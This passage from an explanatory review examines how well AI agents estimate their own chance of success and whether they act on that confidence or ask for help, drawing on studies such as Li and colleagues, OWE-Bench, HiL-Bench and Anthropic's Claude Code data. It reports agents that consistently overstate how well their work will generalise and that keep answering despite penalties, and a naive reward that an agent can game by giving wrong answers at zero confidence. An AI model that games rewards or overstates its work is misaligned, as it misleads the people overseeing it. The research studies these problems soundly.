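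Between the 25% and 75% marks of a run, the agents' mean estimate of their chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate ended up below its actual success rate. Confidence fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the decline did little to distinguish them. For Claude it fell slightly more on the successes (46 points against 38), so a supervisor who stopped its runs when confidence dropped would have stopped good ones at least as readily as bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, because its estimates had become better at separating successes from failures by the halfway point (AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64).

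In a small test with a sample of 25, reviewers did not consistently favour patches from their own model. The GPT reviewer's average confidence was 74% for GPT's patches and 51% for Gemini's, but the Gemini reviewer also preferred GPT's patches, at 91% against 72% for its own. GPT did solve more of the tasks, so both reviewers may have detected a real difference in quality while setting every figure much too high.

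### What a search for bugs adds

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewer to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate. On one patch for the Open Library website, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the new field out of the page, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Overall, the prompt lowered ECE for all three models but raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

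A lower expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't by itself show that the reviewer learned anything about the patches. When agents succeed a third of the time or less and reviewers expect success most of the time, any instruction that lowers every estimate will improve calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured separately how much the prompt lowered estimates for working and failing patches. A reviewer that has found real bugs should lower its estimates more for the failing patches.

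The bug-hunting prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones, so it did almost nothing to separate the two. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction, fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a success rate. Applying it to the ordinary estimates cut ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the bug-hunting prompt. But the ordinary estimates are so weakly related to whether a patch works that the corrected ones must nearly all be close to 35%, so they hardly help anyone choose which patches to check.

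The prompt may have helped the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Neither difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.18$ and $p = 0.09$), so a larger sample is needed to tell whether searching for bugs improves discrimination.

### Web research, where confidence becomes informative at the end

Li and colleagues (August 2026) got a much more encouraging result by asking the working agent itself to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 with every search or page visit. Their five open-weight models answered 646 questions, eight times each. The questions came from the web-research set BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam.

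At the end of a run, this confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85, and its lowest AUROC for any pairing of model and question set was 0.74. It did better than every measure based on token probabilities in nearly all of the 15 pairings. Li and colleagues also measured agreement among the eight runs for two of the models. For both models, final confidence did better than agreement on both BrowseComp sets, and it required one run instead of eight.

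Earlier in the run, confidence was little use for predicting whether the agent would finish the task correctly. Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and none had reached 0.70 by 90% of the way through. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than written confidence alone.

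The agents were overconfident throughout. Halfway through, their mean confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34. Both times, the ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and success rate, which can only happen when overconfidence in some bins isn't offset by underconfidence in others. The agents were therefore overconfident at every level of confidence they stated, including the low ones.

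Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. They detected switches with 24 text patterns for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". The patterns almost never flagged a switch that hadn't happened, but they missed about a quarter of the switches that human readers found. Even so, they detected at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Many early figures therefore come from searches that the agent later abandoned, as in the headmaster example.

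Two other results support this explanation. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the AUROC rose from 0.49–0.57 just before the last switch to 0.74–0.82 five steps after it, across easy, medium and hard questions. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks where agents switch direction much less often, confidence halfway through was more informative, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 in three models. But steps after the last switch also come later in the task, so the before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of settling on a direction from the effect of being near the end.

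Li and colleagues checked whether the wording of the request was another cause. Their main prompt asked how likely the next action was to return useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. When they gave Qwen3.5-122B-A10B two prompts that did ask about the final answer, the pattern was the same.

If a supervisor steps in whenever an agent's confidence is below 90%, the usefulness of that rule depends on when confidence is measured. Halfway through a run, the rule catches 96% of the failures, but only because it flags roughly nine runs in ten. Just 64% of the flagged runs go on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, the rule flags about 53 runs in 100 and catches 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs are failures.

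Li and colleagues then compared two existing ways of acting on low confidence. AUQ makes the agent pause and rethink during the run when its confidence drops below 80%. BrowseConf-Neg restarts the task if confidence in the final answer is below 90%, for up to ten runs in total, and tells the agent that the earlier answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in both models tested and on all three question sets, and accuracy kept rising with each extra attempt.

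### Why step-by-step confidence can't simply be multiplied

Since the main prompt asked about single steps, these runs also show what goes wrong when someone multiplies per-step confidence to predict the outcome. The earlier example of twenty independent steps at 95%, which gives a 36% chance of success, makes long tasks look hard but possible. With real figures the result is absurd. A BrowseComp run takes about 32 steps. If each had a 77% chance of going right, which was the agents' mean confidence halfway through, and every one had to go right, the chance of success would be

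$$0.77^{32} \approx 0.0002,$$

or about one run in 4,300. The agents answered 32% of the questions correctly.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives too low an estimate of its chance of finishing the task correctly, because agents can recover from failed steps. On the BrowseComp questions that GLM-4.7 usually got right, 64% of its runs still changed direction at least once. Some of the per-step confidence was misplaced, but correcting it would make the estimate even lower.

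Averaging confidence across the steps avoids the absurd number, but the average still includes confidence from abandoned searches as well as from the one that produced the answer. In all 15 pairings of model and question set, the average had a lower AUROC than the final confidence score alone.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Kaddour and colleagues | Li and colleagues, research | Li and colleagues, command line |
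|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 software repairs | 646 questions, eight runs each | 89 tasks |
| Who gives the estimate | Separate reviewer, unable to run code | The working agent | The working agent |
| AUROC at the end | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.87 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the upper ends of the intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.70 and 0.67) are below the lowest of Li and colleagues' results. The explanation also cannot be that confidence is informative in research but not in programming, because TerminalBench tasks also involve commands and code.

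Differences between the models are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the two studies had no models in common. Gemini 3 Pro's score certainly suffered because its estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank tasks. But the five models Li and colleagues tested range from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, and their average AUROC at the end stayed between 0.82 and 0.88, with no clear trend by size. It would be surprising if three leading commercial models all lacked an ability that these five share.

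That leaves what the estimator had seen, which seems to me the likeliest explanation but for which the evidence is thin.

The reviewer of a software repair read the patch but could not run it, while the research agent had opened the pages its answer came from. In one small experiment, Li and colleagues used GLM-5.1 to monitor GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence did (AUROC 0.68 against 0.56), but at the end the agent's confidence was the better predictor (0.93 against 0.81). The monitor checked for signs of trouble and did not review the answer, so this is only a hint that working agents have useful information that an observer lacks.

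How easily an agent can check its result probably matters too. On BrowseComp, it can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question. Final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.89 there, compared with 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, where many questions offer no such clues. A software patch is harder to check because it has to pass tests that the reviewer never saw.

### Search tools and code tools

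If checking matters, confidence should depend on what an agent's tools return. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B. It tested the model in three conditions: without tools, with tools and a prompt explaining them, and with tools after reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) had taught the model to use them. It then averaged the model's confidence in its wrong answers, using only questions the model got wrong in all three conditions.

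| Mean confidence in wrong answers | No tools | Tools, prompt only | Tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search: HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code: MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and a page that shares words with the question can look like support for a wrong answer.

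The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the search questions were all factual and the code questions were all mathematical. Code also left the model's confidence in wrong mathematical answers high, lowering it from 97% to a little under 90%, which is about as high as its confidence in wrong factual answers without any tool.

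Xuan and colleagues then tried to fix the problem through training, with a reward that depended on the agent's stated confidence as well as its answers. An obvious reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. But a wrong answer at 0% confidence then earns zero, the same as a right answer at 0%, so the agent can avoid a penalty by giving wrong answers with no confidence. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%.

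Their alternative keeps right and wrong answers apart. For confidence $c$ and positive constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1 - c)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -\beta_2\, c^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The reward is now always at least 1 for a right answer and never more than 0 for a wrong one, and in both cases it still favors honest confidence. On factual questions from a set the agents had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.44 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.29 to 0.11 for Qwen3-4B, while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. AUROC also rose, so the agents' stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, not just lower overall. Xuan and colleagues also found that the gains carried over from searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia to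 searching the live web.

The remedy helped less with hard mathematics: ECE on AIME 2025 competition problems fell from 0.69 to 0.52, which is still very poor. All of these models are small and gave short answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies similar training to predicting the outcome of long tasks.

### The newest models on day-long engineering work

More capable models still have this problem. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents could test their work on some provided cases but were scored on hidden ones, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of what is attainable. For the 21 tasks where the researchers could also score the provided cases, each model then read the log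 of its own run and forecast its hidden score.

All 14 models forecast scores that were too high, by 21 points on average, from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. Each forecast included a range that should have contained the score 80% of the time, but the score fell within the range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%. The forecasts were too high even though the prompt pointed out the difference between provided and hidden cases and asked for the main risk, which should have encouraged lower forecasts.

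The agents erred mostly by overestimating how well their work would carry over to hidden cases. Scores were 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, but the agents expected a difference of only 5.5 points. Gemini 4 Argon's best program for turning technical drawings into 3D models rebuilt two example parts perfectly, but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds.

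A check can only reveal failures on the kind of case it covers, and more checking of the same sort did not help. In about half the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalise, but its forecasts were as inflated as those in the other runs. Cole and colleagues also gave agents another hour on finished work from two tasks, and told some of them to validate every change on the provided cases. The agents with those instructions were more likely to hand the work back unchanged (18% against 3%), but their scores were no better.

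Discrimination was again better than calibration. Each model made eight attempts at a task, and choosing the attempt with the highest forecast captured 41% of the improvement possible with a perfect choice. Choosing by the score on the provided cases captured 50%. A supervisor could therefore use the order of the forecasts to pick among attempts while ignoring their exact values.

In these runs, the estimates that agents gave while working were 25 points too high, slightly worse than the forecasts made later from the log. Doing the work may help an agent rank its results, but it evidently doesn't lower the agent's overall confidence. The error is this large partly because Cole and colleagues excluded tasks from the benchmark if leading agents already did well on them.

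### When agents claim too little

Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In October 2026, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models read recent papers on language processing and propose 415 small experiments. The models estimated the probability that each result would pass a threshold they had set themselves, and another agent ran the experiments. On average, the two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, gave probabilities that were too low, while Muse Spark 1.3 and three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) gave probabilities that were too high.

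However, some models had set harder tests than others. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required a result to clear the threshold even after allowing for statistical uncertainty, and only 25% of their sound experiments passed. The two Claude models mostly used a plain threshold, and 52% of their sound experiments passed. The direction of the error may therefore reflect the difficulty of the tests as much as the models themselves.

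The model that designed an experiment predicted its result no better than a fresh copy that had read only the paper and the proposals. Neither had seen any results, so this doesn't contradict the findings on web research. It suggests that any advantage working agents have comes from what happens during the work rather than from having planned it.

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes an audit in which expert forecasters examined 130 of the worst predictions that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 made about world events. The questions came from a benchmark called BTF-2. Its builders collect web pages for each question while the outcome is still unknown, so an agent can research the question later without finding the answer (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*).

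For one question, the agent had to estimate the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which implies 1.34 million voters. The agent then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than two million people voted. For another question, the agent correctly described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, and it cited a precedent. It put the chance of adoption at 8%, and the Council adopted a resolution in the way the agent had described.

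Because the auditors chose the agent's worst predictions, the audit can't show that it was underconfident on average. Events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time, and in another of the failures the agent gave an 85% chance to a fall in the Argentine peso that turned out too small. An 8% chance of a resolution is a 92% chance of no resolution, so judged by the outcome alone, the agent was overconfident that nothing would happen. It was underconfident only in the sense that it trusted its own analysis too little. In the New York case, a person who read the forecast without the reasoning would have seen 25% and missed the calculation that supported the opposite conclusion.

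## Do agents act on the confidence they state?

A supervisor who tells an agent to act only when it is sure needs the agent to estimate its confidence accurately and to follow that estimate. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds only when it is at least 90% sure that the customer deserves one. An agent that always states 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time follows the rule, yet loses the shop money because its estimates are wrong. Another agent states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but breaks the rule by issuing the refunds anyway. Correcting the percentages against past results would help with the first agent but not the second.

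Two studies, from December 2025 and January 2026, measured models' decisions as well as their confidence estimates and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In both, a model could only proceed or decline. It could not ask a person for missing information, which is another way of holding back.

### Contracts that cost money to fail

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model attempted each task and, separately, estimated its chance of solving it. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most models' estimates separated the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance. Overconfidence fell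 steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, paying $1 for working code with a $1 penalty for code that failed. The model wrote its chance of success, then "YES" to accept or "NO" to decline. If it accepted, it learned whether its code had passed. The whole history stayed in its prompt. Across 512 sequences, half the contracts were for tasks the model could solve and half for tasks it could not, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. Accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

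GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose. Its estimates fell much less, and its AUROC did not improve. It could still earn more because a model that ranks tasks somewhat better than chance wastes that ability by accepting all of them. If its favourite half of the contracts succeeds 70% of the time, taking only those earns

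$$0.5 \times (0.70 - 0.30) = \$0.20$$

per contract offered. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also gained mainly by accepting less. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, despite repeated failures.

### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models decided roughly rationally given their own estimates, and lost money because those estimates were too high. A model that gives itself an 80% chance of success is right to accept a contract at these prices, and it loses money only because its real chance is lower. To test this, the researchers grouped the decisions by the model's profit at the time and found the confidence cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly sorted nearly all the decisions. They were generally above the break-even point of 50%, which the researchers interpreted as risk aversion.

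This is weaker evidence of rationality than it sounds. The researchers fitted the cut-offs to the decisions, so a close match shows that a model was consistent, but not that its cut-off suited the stakes. They also report that each model's choices fit a utility function $u$ that rises with profit $w$, as a rational agent's should. But that follows automatically from their method. A model with cut-off $p$ is indifferent about a contract when

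$$p\,[u(w+1) - u(w)] = (1-p)\,[u(w) - u(w-1)],$$

so each extra dollar is worth $(1-p)/p$ times as much as the one before. That is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so the utility function can't fail to rise.

For caution about money to explain a cut-off of 70%, each dollar would have to be worth only 43% of the previous one, which is strange for such small sums. The models may instead have acted as if their chances of success were somewhat lower than the percentages they stated. The prompt included a statement that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and some models responded by accepting far fewer contracts while lowering their estimates only a little.

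### Growing confidence on longer tasks

Even an agent that acts on its confidence estimates will make bad decisions if those estimates drift upwards as it works. Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked for a new confidence estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

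The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on repairs they would complete, which at first improved their AUROC. They then slowly became more confident on repairs they would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting value. If such an agent were told to stop whenever its confidence was below 60%, it would become less likely to stop the longer it worked on a repair it couldn't finish. Kaddour and colleagues saw estimates fall during a run, but those came from a separate reviewer and from other models. A supervisor therefore can't assume confidence will drift in a particular direction.

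### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer, whereas Barkan and colleagues kept the prices in their contracts fixed. Under the scoring stated in the prompt, a model earned one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The model also had to give a confidence figure. The researchers tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

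Under the $k/(k+1)$ rule for declining to answer, a model that loses four points for each wrong answer should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. If it answered ten questions on which it was 70% sure, it should expect seven right answers and three wrong ones, for a total of 7 − 12 = −5 points, so it should abstain from all ten. With a penalty of 100 points, it should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

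The models kept answering nearly every question despite the penalty, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. Wang and colleagues divided each score by one plus the penalty to make scores comparable across penalties. Abstaining from every question scores zero.

| | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that fit the model's own confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score if it had followed its confidence |
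|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The last two columns separate losses due to bad decisions from those due to bad confidence estimates. GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 51% when answering required more than 90%, so nearly all of its loss came from answering anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have incurred more than half of its loss if it had acted on its stated confidence, because it gave high confidence to many wrong answers. For nine of the ten models, bad decisions accounted for more than half of the loss.

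However, most of the improvement in the last column came from answering less often, so it doesn't show that the models knew which questions to answer. All ten would have scored below zero by following their confidence, so they would have done better to abstain every time. On the easy mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano would have scored slightly lower by following its confidence, because it was underconfident there and would have withheld right answers.

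Wang and colleagues also told models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

### Why the two studies disagree

Barkan and colleagues showed that decisions follow confidence when the stakes are fixed, and Wang and colleagues showed that the confidence cut-off for acting doesn't rise when the stakes do. These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A model that always acts when it is more than 60% sure would look consistent in the contract experiment, where the prices never changed, but would do badly once the penalty reached 10 points, where the break-even point is 91%.

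The prompts probably account for much of the rest. In the contract experiment, a model wrote its percentage and then its decision on the same line, before starting the task. The penalty prompt asked for the model's "best answer" and then its confidence, which encourages answering. An earlier study, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (March 2025), also stated payoffs in the prompt, including the one-point reward and four-point penalty worked through above. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) reports that models in the earlier study chose better when they had only the decision to make, or when the researchers split the work into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

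In Moon's own experiment, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models abstained. The experiment tested 12 versions of small open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) on factual questions, using a rule proposed for benchmark scoring that states the required confidence outright. At a required confidence of 75%, the models abstained from 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. An agent that often declines may therefore be responding to how the prompt offers that option, and it may not become more cautious when its supervisor asks it to.

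A reward for abstaining can also have more effect than a penalty for mistakes. In *I-CALM* (April 2026), multiplying the penalty by 100 left the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong at about 42%, while multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 cut that share to 29%. But abstaining then earned 40 points and a right answer only one, so the model would have scored highest by never answering.

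Larger models can respond to an explicit cut-off. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026) measured confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions before offering any way to abstain. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, confidence predicted which questions a model would later decline. The best evidence that confidence can cause the decision comes from directly altering Gemma's internal activity. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7% of the time when pushed towards high confidence.

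When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o how confident it had to be to answer, it abstained more as the required confidence rose, but it was far too cautious. Even at 80% confidence, it abstained about half the time when the prompt required only 46%. Abstaining meant consulting an all-knowing model, which may have raised the abstention rate. The same prompt produced very few abstentions from Gemma, so the researchers had to choose a new wording from 20 paraphrases.

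An agent that acts on its stated confidence can still make bad decisions if that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided separately whether to show the answer to a user. For four models without reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3), the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68. The ratings generally predicted the later decision better, in some cases by about 0.25. Stated confidence may partly measure a model's readiness to stand by its answer. If so, the model's decisions would look rational, as they did in the contract experiment, but would be no safer.

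### Confident captures in a game with a hidden royal piece

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, August 2026) examined a model's confidence as it acted, using a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. Every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was.

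A capture counts as "correct" here if it took the royal piece, though capturing an ordinary rook can also be an excellent move. The captures often had little to do with the model's stated beliefs. Of the 91 captures Joshi analysed for this, only 24 took a piece on the model's list of suspects, about as many as chance would predict. In one game, the model gave two pieces a 70% and a 20% chance of being royal, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that third piece was royal.

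The result is clear evidence that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite makes bad estimates, but the size of the error probably doesn't generalize to other agents. The model had already ranked worst calibrated of 15 models on another benchmark. Captures are also a biased sample, because pieces that are easy to take are less likely to be royal. The other four configurations did better, though on few captures: GPT-5 mini was right on 2 of 14, Gemini 3 Flash on 7 of 24 (and 4 of 10 when allowed more reasoning), and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4 of 8.

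The hidden piece may also have been impossible to find. The opponent followed a fixed program that moved its royal status at nearly random times, and no method Joshi tried reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over all the pieces. A well-calibrated player would have given every piece a low probability. Joshi argues that the model had a specific problem at the moment of action, because over 98% of its excess Brier score came from the high-confidence captures. But a wrong guess at 70% adds 0.49 to the total and one at 10% adds only 0.01, so any overconfident model would show much the same pattern.

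Joshi did not test whether results in this game predict behaviour elsewhere. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, November 2025) provides some evidence from more ordinary settings. It compares models' confidence in static tests with their behaviour in interactive ones. According to Joshi, the models often acted against their earlier confidence when they bet on prediction markets, decided whether to use a tool or faced a user who challenged their answer. Good calibration on test questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent will hold back when it should.

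## Do agents stop and ask when they should?

In the experiments with contracts and penalties, a model could only proceed or decline. An agent at work can usually also ask the person who gave it the task, but whether that helps depends on what the agent is unsure about. The coding agent in the opening example might doubt that its new retry function will stop the double charges. The developer can't settle that, but a test might. If the agent doesn't know whether the bank has already reversed some of the forty charges, it can look that up. Asking helps when the agent doesn't know whether the shop would rather refund customers or give them store credit, because it can't work that out or look it up.

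An agent may be 60% sure because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and a single confidence figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Only a vague request is a reason to ask the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) therefore has the agent either ask the user a question or check with tools, depending on the kind of doubt. One of its prompts limits the model's questions to what the user intends, excluding data that tools can retrieve.

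### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported how often people and the agent stop each other in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as tasks got harder, but their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions. Claude itself sorted the reasons for stops into groups, and these were the most common:

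| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
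| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In 59% of its stops, Claude asks the user to choose between approaches, clarify a vague request or give approval, which are mostly matters for the user. Doubt about its own ability is not a common reason for stopping. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, and some of these were probably cases where Claude should have asked and didn't.

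Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, may ask unnecessary questions, and may be responding to product features such as Plan Mode. The warning matters more than the interpretation because, if complex tasks take more steps, an agent that asked at random would also ask more often on them.

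Experienced users approve fewer of Claude's actions in advance but interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving its actions about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may reflect who keeps using the product, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions. In either case, users who have switched off approvals depend more on the agent to flag uncertainty.

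### HiL-Bench: tasks with planted gaps

To judge whether an agent asks at the right moments, a researcher has to know what it needed to ask. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) therefore removes or obscures information in tasks that leading models could otherwise mostly solve. Half of the 300 tasks are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, and half require writing a SQL database query.

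Each task has three to five deliberate gaps, called blockers. About 42% are missing information, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for northern California schools that names southern ones. Human annotators wrote the blockers, and reviewers rejected any that an agent could resolve by searching the files or guessing a common default, such as three retries. Each task also had to be one that models failed at least 95% of the time without help, and that at least one model completed close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

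Most blockers become visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description but couldn't inspect the database, the share of SQL blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. So an agent can't do well by sending a list of questions before it starts.

The agent asks questions through a tool called `ask_human`, which uses a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A very broad question counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers several blockers gets the answer to only one. The tool is stricter than many real colleagues, who would answer "is there anything else I should know?" with something useful.

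Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, recall is the share of blockers that it asks about, and Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent uncovers four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4 in 50, or 8%. The ordinary average of those figures would be 44%. Ask-F1 is

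$$\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} = 0.145,$$

or 14.5%, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts. An agent can't raise its score much by asking about everything.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, together with the quality of its questions.

| | Solved with full information | Solved with `ask_human` | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
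|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software repair** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
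| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The sharp drop in solved tasks makes agents look worse at asking questions than they are, because missing a single blocker makes an agent fail the whole task. Claude's recall on SQL was 61%. If a task had four blockers and Claude found each one independently, it would find all four 14% of the time in a single attempt. It would find all four in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, close to the 39% of tasks it solved. To find all four in 80% of single attempts, an agent would need a recall of about 95%. Real requests probably have fewer gaps that an agent can't guess and that would make it fail, so the drop in everyday work should be smaller.

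### How agents miss the moment to ask

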